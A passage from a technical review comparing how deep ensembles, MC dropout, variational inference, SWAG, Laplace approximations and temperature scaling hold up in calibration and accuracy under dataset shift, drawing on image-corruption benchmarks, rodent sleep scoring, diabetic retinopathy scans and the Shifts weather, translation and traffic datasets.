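Four of these datasets can be used to check calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues also describe posts from the ten other newsgroups as shifted data, but these posts belong to classes absent from training, so that test, like the bacteria test, can only show whether uncertainty rises. Rotation also has a limit, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

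The seven methods were a single network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. Ovadia and colleagues used an automatic search to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate, based on log loss on held-out, unshifted data (10,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10). They skipped this search on ImageNet, which may have affected one of the results there.

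### Photographs under 80 corruptions

Applying the 16 corruptions at five strengths gives 80 corrupted copies of each test set, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE over these copies, and the median Brier score, which is summed rather than averaged over classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier, median | ImageNet: ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier, median |
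|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
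| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

A quartile here means only that a quarter of the 80 copies gave a higher value. It doesn't correspond to a severity level, and the copies that were hardest for one method may not have been hardest for another. The quartiles describe variation between corruptions, not between training runs, so they don't show how much the medians would change in a second run. A gap as small as the one between dropout and the ensemble on CIFAR-10 (0.034 and 0.037) is best treated as a tie.

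On the harder corruptions, the ensemble was clearly the best calibrated method. Its upper-quartile ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for the next best method, and on ImageNet its upper-quartile ECE was about half that of the next best. It also had the highest accuracy under shift on both datasets. But an ECE of 0.110 still means that confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average, and the ECE was higher than that on a quarter of the corrupted copies. Every method, including the ensemble, became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption got stronger.

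Temperature scaling shows that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration under shift. At the lower quartile of the CIFAR-10 results, where the corruption is mild, its ECE was 0.022 and the ensemble's was 0.031. At the upper quartile, the ensemble had the lower ECE. The temperature was fitted on clean images, so it was about right only for images that were still nearly clean. Temperature scaling still cut the single network's median ECE by more than half.

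On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower ECE than the single network but a worse Brier score and a worse median log loss (3.046 against 2.912), so it probably lost accuracy or became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody tuned the dropout rate on ImageNet, so a better rate might have avoided this. Dropout had better CIFAR-10 medians than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but on ImageNet it beat all of them only on ECE. Temperature scaling and last-layer dropout both had better Brier scores and log losses there, so the results only partly support Ovadia and colleagues' conclusion that dropout consistently beat these methods.

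Mean-field variational inference did fairly well on CIFAR-10. Its upper-quartile Brier score (0.604) was second only to the ensemble's (0.572). However, some of this robustness may come from its network's lack of batch normalization, since the tissue-image experiments of Seligmann and colleagues suggest that stored normalization statistics can greatly hurt performance under shift. There is no ImageNet result because Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get the method working at that scale.

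### Digits, clicks, text and genomes

On MNIST, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits were heavily rotated or displaced. This was partly because it was less confident than the others overall, which helps on any sufficiently damaged data, but its high-confidence predictions were also more accurate than those of the other methods. The ranking did not carry over to the larger datasets. A method that does best on rotated digits may be average on photographs, or may not train at all, and Ovadia and colleagues warn against generalising from MNIST.

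The advertising data led to a different kind of disagreement. The network predicts clicks from 13 numbers and 26 category labels, and randomizing the labels roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time. The table gives medians over the levels of randomization. For comparison, the last row gives calculated values for a model that always predicts the overall click rate, about a quarter, whatever the input.

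| Method | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.385 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
| MC dropout | 0.373 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.379 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.396 | 0.633 | 0.127 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.512 | 7.479 | 0.254 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.366 | 0.552 | 0.100 |
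| Constant guess at the click rate | about 0.38 | about 0.57 | about 0 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score and log loss, and dropout had the best ECE of the trained models. When more than 60% of the labels were random, dropout also had a slightly better Brier score than the ensemble. The separation between clicks and non-clicks in the ensemble's probabilities worsened faster than in those of any other method.

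The constant guess puts these differences in perspective. By log loss, only the ensemble did better than a model that never looks at its input, and the single network did much worse. (A constant guess is useless for ranking advertisements, of course, and ensembles ranked them better than the other methods at most levels of shift.)

Temperature scaling made the single network worse here. A temperature below 1 would explain this, because it makes predictions more confident. If the network was slightly underconfident on familiar data, scaling would have raised its confidence, and the shift then made more of its predictions wrong.

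The variational model's figures were identical at every quartile. A model that always answers "no click" with near certainty would score almost exactly 0.512 and 0.254 whatever the inputs, so training had probably collapsed to that answer. This is a failure of optimization, and the figures don't show how a well-trained variational model would behave under this shift.

On text, the ensemble was the only method whose uncertainty was consistently higher for posts from the ten other newsgroups than for posts from those seen in training. The last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the single network did. On the DNA data, the ensemble again had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, but even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more. A well-calibrated method would have been right at least 90% of the time. The test mixed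 bacteria seen in training with unseen ones, and any answer about an unseen one counted as wrong.

### Width, members and passes

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so it might perform better simply because it is larger. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network for CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the original ones. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the wider networks were still smaller than the ensemble. But if size alone explained the ensemble's advantage, they should have shown some improvement.

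They also varied the number of members up to 50. On blurred photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the improvement in Brier score came from the first five. Simple arithmetic accounts for this. Suppose the members are independent draws from the same training procedure, and let $V$ be the variance of their probabilities around the average prediction, summed over the classes and averaged over the test cases. The expected score of an ensemble of $M$ members is then

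$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}_M] = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{V}{M}$$

where $\text{Brier}_\infty$ is the score of an unlimited ensemble. Going from one member to an unlimited number gains $V$, and $M$ members obtain a share $1 - 1/M$ of that gain. Five members get 80% of it, ten get 90% and 50 get 98%. The formula doesn't depend on the data, so a five-member ensemble is a sensible default under shift too.

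The same formula applies to random passes through a dropout or variational network, where the improvement also flattened after about five passes. The 2019 comparison used 128, far more than it needed, so its gap in prediction compute between dropout and ensembles came largely from that choice. The methods differ in the size of $V$ and in $\text{Brier}_\infty$, the level that the score approaches, which more passes can't lower.

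For the last-layer methods, extra samples barely changed the Brier score. The formula then implies that $V$ is small, so the samples, which all share the same features, gave nearly the same predictions.

### SWAG on a second collection of photographs

The 2019 comparison included neither SWAG nor the Laplace approximation. Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG by training networks on CIFAR-10 and testing them on STL-10, which has similar classes but photographs from a different source. The table shows the results for a Wide ResNet 28-10. SWA is the single network with SWAG's mean weights, and both temperature scaling and dropout are applied to this network.

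| Method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on STL-10 | Log loss on STL-10 | Accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.017 | 0.156 | 1.131 | 76.8% |
| SWA | 0.009 | 0.141 | 1.005 | 77.5% |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.137 | 0.971 | 77.5% |
| SWA with MC dropout | 0.009 | 0.142 | 0.991 | 76.9% |
| SWAG | 0.009 | 0.102 | 0.871 | 77.1% |

On photographs like those in the training data, the ECE of the last four methods differs by at most about 0.001, too little to choose between them. On STL-10, SWAG is clearly the best of the four. Their accuracy is nearly the same, so SWAG's better log loss must come from its predicted probabilities.

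SWAG also had the lowest ECE and log loss on STL-10 with two other networks. With a VGG-16, SWAG reduced ECE on STL-10 from 0.215 for the single network to 0.146, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.209. The VGG-16 figures vary by less than 0.01 between runs, so the gap is not due to chance. Maddox and colleagues do not report variation on STL-10 for the two larger networks, which suggests a single run for each.

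The results are good evidence that a distribution around one solution can improve calibration under a moderate natural shift. They don't show how SWAG compares with a deep ensemble under that shift, because the paper's only ensemble results are for clean CIFAR-100 images. On those images, SWAG had a log loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. The ensembles had no temperature scaling, although single networks of the same type were badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10.

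### Laplace and the choice of a variant

Daxberger and colleagues also used rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but compared a different set of methods: a five-member ensemble, mean-field variational inference, SWAG and two versions of last-layer Laplace. One was the default in their software. The other used a full covariance matrix for the last layer and a different estimate of the curvature, and they chose it because it had been the most robust to shift in an earlier search over many variants.

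Under corruption, all the Bayesian methods were much better calibrated than the single network, and the default Laplace version was competitive with the ensemble. The robust Laplace version had the best calibration under shift but was slightly worse on clean data. Its comparison with the ensemble was uneven, because it had been selected for its performance on unfamiliar inputs, while the ensemble used its standard settings. The default version's result is more informative, and it is still impressive for a method that requires almost no more computation than a single network.

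It also conflicts with the poor results of last-layer methods in 2019. Those methods learned or injected randomness in the last layer during training, whereas Laplace adds it after training. The 2019 result is therefore evidence against those methods, not against representing uncertainty in the last layer.

The results on unseen-class inputs show the limits of this approach. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Daxberger and colleagues averaged over three collections of unfamiliar pictures:

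| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar pictures | AUROC for detecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 0.913 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, robust version | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The robust Laplace version cut confidence on unfamiliar images by 20 points but distinguished them from familiar ones barely better than the single network did, so it must have lowered confidence on familiar images too. Variational inference was almost as low in confidence and had the worst detection in the table. The ensemble was more confident than either method and detected unfamiliar images best, so a clinic that refers a fixed share of its cases would have more reason to choose the ensemble than the calibration results suggest.

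Daxberger and colleagues also ran last-layer Laplace on five datasets with natural shifts, including tissue images, satellite photographs and product reviews. It was much better calibrated than the single network and about as well calibrated as an ensemble or temperature scaling. Temperature scaling uses one constant for all inputs, so its similar result suggests that Laplace's input-dependent correction contributed little on those data.

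### Variational training at scale

The 2019 finding that variational inference is hard to train on large problems no longer holds. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) used IVON, the newer method for learning an independent Gaussian for each weight, to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and several transformers. Training with IVON takes about as long as training with a standard optimizer. Using only the mean weights, the ResNet-50 reached 77.2% accuracy, in line with ordinarily trained ResNet-50s.

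The benefit of the learned variances is less clear. On clean ImageNet images, the mean network had an ECE of 0.035. Averaging four samples reduced it to 0.016, but temperature scaling the mean network reduced it to 0.013 with a single forward pass. The variances were more useful in a transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the largest share of images that this model could answer while keeping its error rate below 1%, which was 52% with temperature scaling and 56% with four samples.

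They also attacked the cost of prediction. Their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation, makes one pass through the network and carries a mean and a variance for every internal signal. If a weight has mean $\mu_w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the signal it multiplies has mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the product has variance

$$(\sigma_w^2 + \mu_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mu_x^2$$

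provided that the two are independent. Similar rules cover the other layers, and a few scaling factors, fitted on held-out data, correct the errors that build up with depth. The pass takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it raised the share of answerable images to 57%, slightly more than four samples did. An old objection to variational networks, that each prediction needs dozens of passes, has therefore lost much of its force.

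All these measurements use clean images. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, tested IVON on inputs from unseen classes as a baseline for their own optimizer. The table gives AUROC for detecting those inputs, averaged over three runs.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Single network | IVON | MC dropout | SWAG |
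|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing; letters | 0.767 | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.731 |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100; TinyImageNet photographs | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.718 | – |

IVON beats the single network on small greyscale images but loses to it on colour photographs, much as variational inference led on MNIST in the 2019 comparison but fell behind on other datasets. The similarity may be an accident of tuning, because Singh and colleagues tuned thoroughly only on the clothing dataset and took their settings for the other two from an earlier paper. On CIFAR-100, IVON's accuracy was 60.7% against 64.9% for the single network, which suggests that the settings were unsuitable.

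Neither paper measures how IVON's calibration changes as images get more corrupted, and neither includes a deep ensemble. IVON's results on clean images may poorly predict its results on corrupted ones, since in the regression tests by Seligmann and colleagues it did badly on ordinary cases and well on those in the gap.

### A corruption test from 2025

A different variational method does have corruption results. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) remove the divergence term from the variational objective and minimise only the expected loss. Without that term, the objective no longer penalises a distribution that shrinks to a single point. They argue that gradient descent prevents this if training starts from the prior, because it changes the distribution only where the training data require it.

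An invented linear model with two weights shows how uncertainty grows as the input becomes less like the training data. Its prediction is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The only training example is the input $(1, 1)$ with the answer 1. Training fixes the sum $w_1 + w_2$ at 1, but gradient descent moves the weights only in the direction of the training input, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 2. After training, the variance of the prediction is 0 for $(1, 1)$, 0.5 for $(1, 0)$, and 2 for $(1, -1)$.

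Suppose we draw many starting points from the prior and train an ordinary linear model from each. Every model ends with a sum of 1 and keeps its own difference, so this ensemble has exactly the same distribution. Wenger and colleagues prove the equivalence for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the result gives some reason to hope that a single training run can reproduce an ensemble's behaviour. In their experiments, only the first and last layers have a distribution over their weights, which can add as little as about 10% to memory use.

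The new method was tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with 15 types of corruption, all at maximum strength, and the results were averaged over five training runs. The baselines included deep ensembles, SWAG, Laplace, temperature scaling and standard variational inference. Ensembles had the lowest error on every dataset, which matches the 2019 result on accuracy. The new method had the second-lowest error, and its log loss and ECE under corruption were lower than the ensemble's on all four datasets.

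Pretraining may have handicapped the ensembles. Except on MNIST, every network started from pretrained weights in all but its first and last layers, so the ensemble members began close together and their predictions may have differed less than they would have with fully random starts. But the new method also led on MNIST, where this doesn't apply. The ensemble's lead in calibration seems to depend on the set-up and on which methods it is compared with, while its lead in accuracy so far does not.

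The results for temperature scaling are harder to reconcile. It was among the three methods with consistently good log loss and ECE, even though all the images were severely corrupted. In the 2019 comparison, it fell well behind ensembles on severe corruption, and on STL-10 it barely helped. One possible reason is that the networks differed in how overconfident they were on clean images before scaling. A network that is very overconfident on clean images gets a high temperature, which also lowers its confidence on corrupted ones. If the network is already nearly calibrated on clean images, its temperature is close to 1 and scaling hardly changes its confidence, however overconfident it is on corrupted images. Reporting the fitted temperature along with the scores would make it possible to check this.

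## Natural shifts in medical and scientific data

Corruption benchmarks change one thing at a time, and each step makes the task harder, so a method that simply becomes less confident as its inputs degrade will do well. Several things usually change together in a real shift, and Sørensen and colleagues point out that synthetic corruptions may represent such combinations poorly.

Natural shifts could change how the methods rank, because they can leave an image sharp but change which features go with which answer. If all the training scans came from one type of camera, separately trained networks may all rely on the same property of that camera and make the same mistakes on scans from another type. Averaging their predictions can't remove these shared mistakes. A change in labelling conventions can also make a network wrong with nothing in the input to indicate it.

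Some natural shifts also make part of the task easier. Suppose half of a new hospital's scans are noisy, while the other half show advanced disease that a model nearly always recognises. Lowering the model's confidence on every scan would help with the noisy half but make it underconfident on the rest.

### Sleep stages in five unfamiliar cohorts

In October 2026, Sørensen and colleagues reported a test of nine inference methods on rodent sleep scoring. The network receives two brain signals and one muscle signal, cut into four-second windows, and labels each window as wake, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training data are 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice from one company, with 36 more for validation and 36 for testing. The shifted data are 50 recordings in five cohorts. One cohort consists of narcoleptic mice from the same company, and the other four come from three outside laboratories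 and include mutant mice and rats. In the outside recordings, the second brain signal comes from the brain's surface instead of from deep inside it, and two people scored each recording instead of one.

The researchers ran every method on two small networks. U-Sleep is a convolutional network originally designed for human sleep, and the CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer that carries information between windows. They tuned one main setting per method, using only familiar validation data. Each ensemble has ten members that started from different random weights, unlike the fine-tuned networks that Seligmann and colleagues tested on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts.

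The table shows macro F1 and the Brier score. F1 for a sleep stage is high only if the network finds most of the windows in that stage and is usually right when it predicts the stage. Macro F1 is the average of the three stages' F1 scores, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. The Brier score here is a sum over classes, multiplied by 100. The shifted values are averages over the five cohorts. MultiSWA is an ensemble of SWA networks, which use SWAG's mean weights. VGD is a variational method that learns only the centre of a fixed-width Gaussian.

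| Method | U-Sleep: F1, familiar | F1, shifted | Brier, shifted | CNN-GRU: F1, familiar | F1, shifted | Brier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 21.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | 23.9 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 21.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 21.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 22.6 | 90.8 | 77.4 | 20.2 |
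| VGD | 90.6 | 75.2 | 25.7 | 91.5 | 79.2 | 18.8 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 19.4 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| SWA | 91.5 | 78.0 | 21.7 | 91.7 | 77.2 | 21.2 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 19.8 | 91.8 | 78.8 | 19.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 16.2 | 91.3 | 79.7 | 18.7 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | 16.6 | 91.9 | 77.7 | 20.9 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 16.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 | 19.3 |

With U-Sleep, all three ensembles clearly beat the single network on shifted data, but their scores are too close to rank. The gain of about six points in macro F1 is roughly three times the gain on familiar data. Part of the gain probably comes from reducing the effect of an unlucky training run. The single network's reported interval on shifted data is ±4.4 points over five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs, so a single U-Sleep could easily score well below 76.

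The CNN-GRU results are less favourable to ensembles. The deep ensemble is still the best method on shifted data, but it leads the single network by only 2.6 points, and VGD, which needs one training run, is half a point behind the ensemble. MultiSWA ties for first on familiar data but loses most of its advantage under shift, where its accuracy of 85.8% is slightly below the single network's 86.4%. The cause is probably the individual SWA members, since a single SWA network gains 1.2 points of macro F1 on familiar data but only 0.1 on shifted data. For this network, someone choosing between these methods on familiar data would have preferred MultiSWA to the deep ensemble, although the deep ensemble does better under shift.

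Adding a local distribution around each solution improved macro F1, log loss and the Brier score under shift, both for single models (SWAG beat SWA) and for ensembles (MultiSWAG beat MultiSWA). But MultiSWAG didn't consistently beat the plain deep ensemble, so most of its benefit seems to come from averaging over separate solutions.

Sørensen and colleagues also ranked all 24 models (eleven for each network, plus two older sleep-scoring programs) by log loss within each cohort and averaged the ranks.

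| Method | Average rank, shifted cohorts | Average rank, familiar and shifted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSWAG | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MultiSWA | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| SWAG | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| SGLD | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| VGD | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| SWA | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Single network | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 18.5 | 18.5 |

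MultiSWAG has the best average rank, but the deep ensemble has the best average log loss under shift with both networks. This can happen because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. MultiSWAG can be slightly ahead in most cohorts while the ensemble does much better in a cohort where losses are large. Both leads are uncertain because the test ensembles shared members from a pool of 20 networks, which makes their intervals too narrow, and because a cohort of four animals counts as much as one with 28 recordings.

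Last-layer Laplace matched the single network to the reported precision, probably because of how the study set it up. The study kept the prior that had worked best for the single network, and a Laplace approximation can't give a weight more variance than the prior does. For U-Sleep the prior variance was 0.000094, so no weight in the last layer could have a standard deviation above 0.01, and training on 3.5 million labelled windows would reduce it further. If an input's features had a squared length of 100, the logit's variance would be at most 0.0094, and the two-class formula would divide the logit by less than 1.002. Daxberger and colleagues treat the prior variance as the main thing to tune. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method in general, but it is a good reason to be careful about reusing a prior from ordinary training.

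Temperature scaling barely helped U-Sleep, reducing its ECE on shifted data from 7.7% to 7.2%. This is consistent with U-Sleep already being well calibrated on familiar data, where its ECE was 1.7%. Scaling made the CNN-GRU's predictions noticeably less confident and improved its log loss, but its ECE stayed at 7.1%. Calibration also varied a lot between cohorts, and a single temperature cannot correct that variation.

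### Detecting the unfamiliar recordings

A laboratory could also use a sleep-scoring model's uncertainty to decide what a person should check. Sørensen and colleagues tested this using the entropy of the averaged prediction as the measure of uncertainty. Each table cell gives U-Sleep's result first, then the CNN-GRU's.

| Test | Single network | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, recordings from the shifted cohorts | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
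| AUROC, windows with signal artifacts | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.69 |
| AUROC, windows where the two scorers disagree | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.054 / 0.055 | 0.027 / 0.036 | 0.026 / 0.048 |

Averaging made unfamiliar recordings easier to detect, although the test is fairly lenient because it averages entropy over a whole day (21,600 windows) before comparing recordings. Deferral also improved. With U-Sleep, the ensemble halved the area under the risk-coverage curve, though part of that reduction comes from its higher accuracy.

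There was no systematic gain for windows on which the human scorers disagree. That makes sense if those windows are inherently ambiguous, because a single network can already learn from its training data that some signals lie between two stages. The aleatoric part of the entropy should then predict disagreement better. It matched or beat total entropy for every method that allows the split, but the largest difference was 0.03 (0.80 against 0.77 for the U-Sleep ensemble), and Sørensen and colleagues don't count this as a consistent improvement. The epistemic part generally did worse.

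Spindle, an older program that combines a small network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another, was the best at detecting unfamiliar recordings, with an AUROC of 0.88, though it is neither an ensemble nor a Bayesian method. Its log loss on shifted data was 0.676, worse than the 0.481 and 0.423 of the two single networks. Spindle is far too confident on all recordings but slightly less so on unfamiliar ones, and AUROC measures only how well its confidence separates the two groups.

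### Retina scans from India

Researchers have compared these methods longest on diabetic retinopathy, where the two main benchmarks give conflicting results for the same shift, from American to Indian scans. Both benchmarks measure how accuracy changes as the model refers its most uncertain cases.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) used a network with about 2.5 million weights and trained nine copies for each method. Band and colleagues later extended the benchmark with more methods and a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many weights. They tested twelve models: a single network, MC dropout, four other variational methods, and a three-member ensemble of each.

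A second test examined a shift in severity. The models were trained only on scans showing moderate disease at most, then tested on 3,524 severe cases. Severe cases usually show stronger versions of the signs found in moderate ones, so a good model should still recognise them.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first with no referral and then on the remaining cases after the model has referred half of them.

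| Method | India, 2019 benchmark | India, later benchmark | Severe cases, later benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.5 → 77.5 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 74.4 → 93.2 |
| MC dropout | 78.6 → 84.1 | 86.8 → 88.1 | 86.4 → 99.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 77.2 → 81.1 | 84.1 → 92.1 | 71.5 → 86.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.8 → 84.3 | 87.5 → 92.4 | 74.5 → 89.8 |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 79.4 → 87.1 | 87.6 → 88.0 | 87.4 → 99.4 |
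| Ensemble of mean-field networks | – | 87.0 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 87.4 |

In the 2019 benchmark, the ensemble of MC dropout networks performed best on the Indian scans, and only the single network had less useful uncertainty estimates than mean-field variational inference. In the later benchmark, mean-field networks gained the most from referral and an ensemble of them performed best, while referring half the cases hardly helped the dropout networks.

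The two experiments differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause. Filos and colleagues gave the mean-field network fewer channels so that it had as many trainable parameters as the other models, and averaged 100 dropout passes. Band and colleagues used five samples per model, prepared the images differently, and changed the variational objective to penalise the spread of each weight but not its mean. A ranking from one natural shift can evidently depend as much on choices like these as on the data.

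The 2019 experiment is unusually well controlled in one respect, since its single network and its MC dropout model are the same trained networks with dropout switched off or on at test time. Referral on the Indian scans raised accuracy by one point with dropout off and by more than five with it on, so the averaging itself improved the ordering of the cases. The later benchmark can't isolate the effect of averaging, because its single network was trained without dropout and MC dropout was already the better classifier on familiar scans, with a diagnostic AUC of 91.4% against 87.4%.

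This AUC, which measures how well a model's probabilities separate diseased from healthy eyes, would have misled a clinic. In the later benchmark, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones, and the single network's rose from 87.4% to 92.2%. But when this network referred the 70% of Indian scans it was least certain about, its AUC on the rest was only 55.4%, barely better than guessing, and its accuracy was 85.4%, slightly lower than with no referral. The shift had made diseased eyes easier to separate from healthy ones but had made the network's confidence much less useful. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian scans to match the American proportions of each disease grade, the order of the methods did not notably change. Different class proportions are therefore not the main explanation, which leaves factors such as equipment and patient population.

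Choosing a method by its performance on familiar data would also have led to a poor choice. On American scans, MC dropout and its ensemble had the best accuracy at every referral rate the benchmark tabulates, and a single dropout model reached 97.4% after half the cases had been referred to an expert. The same model reached 88.1% on Indian scans. Mean-field variational inference was among the weaker methods on American scans but among the best on Indian ones.

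### The severe cases

The ranking reversed again on severe cases, where MC dropout performed best by a wide margin. The MC dropout ensemble also had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the deep ensemble and 0.23 for the single network. Every scan in this test shows disease, so accuracy is the share of diseased eyes that the model classifies correctly, which favours models that tend to predict disease. Better classification probably explains much of dropout's lead, since it also had the highest AUC among the single models on the milder cases.

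The deep ensemble was about as accurate as the single network here (74.5% and 74.4%). After referral it did slightly worse, but within the error margins. One would expect this if the three members missed mostly the same scans. A larger ensemble might have done somewhat better.

Detection scores are hard to interpret on both shifts. When the entropy of the averaged prediction was used to tell Indian from American scans, all twelve models had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.52. Most were therefore more certain about the unfamiliar scans. For severe cases, MC dropout had the lowest AUROC, 0.35, and an ensemble of radial variational networks (a version of mean-field inference that draws its random weights differently) had the highest, 0.80. But that ensemble recognised only 54% of the severe cases. If a shift makes the disease more obvious, a good model should be more certain, so a high detection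 score no longer indicates a better model.

### A few hundred labelled scans

All these results come from models tuned only on familiar scans. Band and colleagues repeated the tuning with added validation data from the shifted datasets, which for the Indian shift meant 733 labelled scans. They used these scans to choose settings, not for training. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy against referral rate on the Indian test scans, in percent.

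| Ensemble | Tuned on American scans | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Radial variational networks | 80.8 | 94.6 |
| Mean-field networks | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| MC dropout networks | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0 | 90.7 |

The radial ensemble went from the worst of the twelve models to the best. The deep ensemble didn't improve, perhaps because it has fewer settings that affect its uncertainty. On severe cases, though, the same procedure raised the deep ensemble's accuracy from 74.5% to 83.1% and narrowed MC dropout's lead.

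The gap between a method tuned with local labels and another tuned without them can be larger than the gap between any two methods tuned on the same data. This is encouraging for a clinic, which can realistically label a few hundred of its own scans. But it makes published rankings hard to use unless the paper reports what data the researchers tuned on.

Some of the retina labels are also wrong. The survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) cites a 2023 comparison by Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues that tested common uncertainty methods on tissue images under domain shift and label noise. Wrong test labels shift measured calibration toward overconfidence. If a two-class model is right 95% of the time with confidence 0.95, and 5% of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is 90.5%. It then looks overconfident by 4.5 points although it is perfectly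 calibrated. Tissue images also have the normalization problem that Seligmann and colleagues found with Camelyon17.

### Weather, translation and traffic

*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) released three large industrial datasets with natural shifts and tested ensembles on each. The weather models predicted temperature and precipitation. They were trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and tested on snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July. The translation models learned English to Russian mainly from news and parliamentary text, and were tested on Reddit posts full of slang and spelling mistakes. The traffic models predicted where nearby vehicles would go over the next five seconds. They were trained on drives in Moscow in dry weather, and tested on drives in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, sometimes in rain or snow.

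BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. The traffic score is a version of log loss. The two traffic models are BC, a simple recurrent network, and DIM, a more flexible generative model.

| Task and score | Members | Familiar: single | Familiar: ensemble | Shifted: single | Shifted: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, typical error in °C (lower is better) | 10 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 2.60 | 2.37 |
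| Precipitation type, accuracy in % | 10 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | 3 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Traffic, BC, log loss (lower is better) | 5 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| Traffic, DIM, log loss (lower is better) | 5 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 76.0 | 78.9 |

The ensembles are modestly better in four of the five rows. For precipitation, the single model lost 22 points of accuracy under the shift, and the ensemble recovered about two of them. The weather models are boosted decision trees rather than neural networks, so those rows are evidence about averaging separately trained models, but not about basins in a network's loss.

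The DIM row looks impossible at first. With ordinary log loss, averaging can't do worse than the members do on average, because

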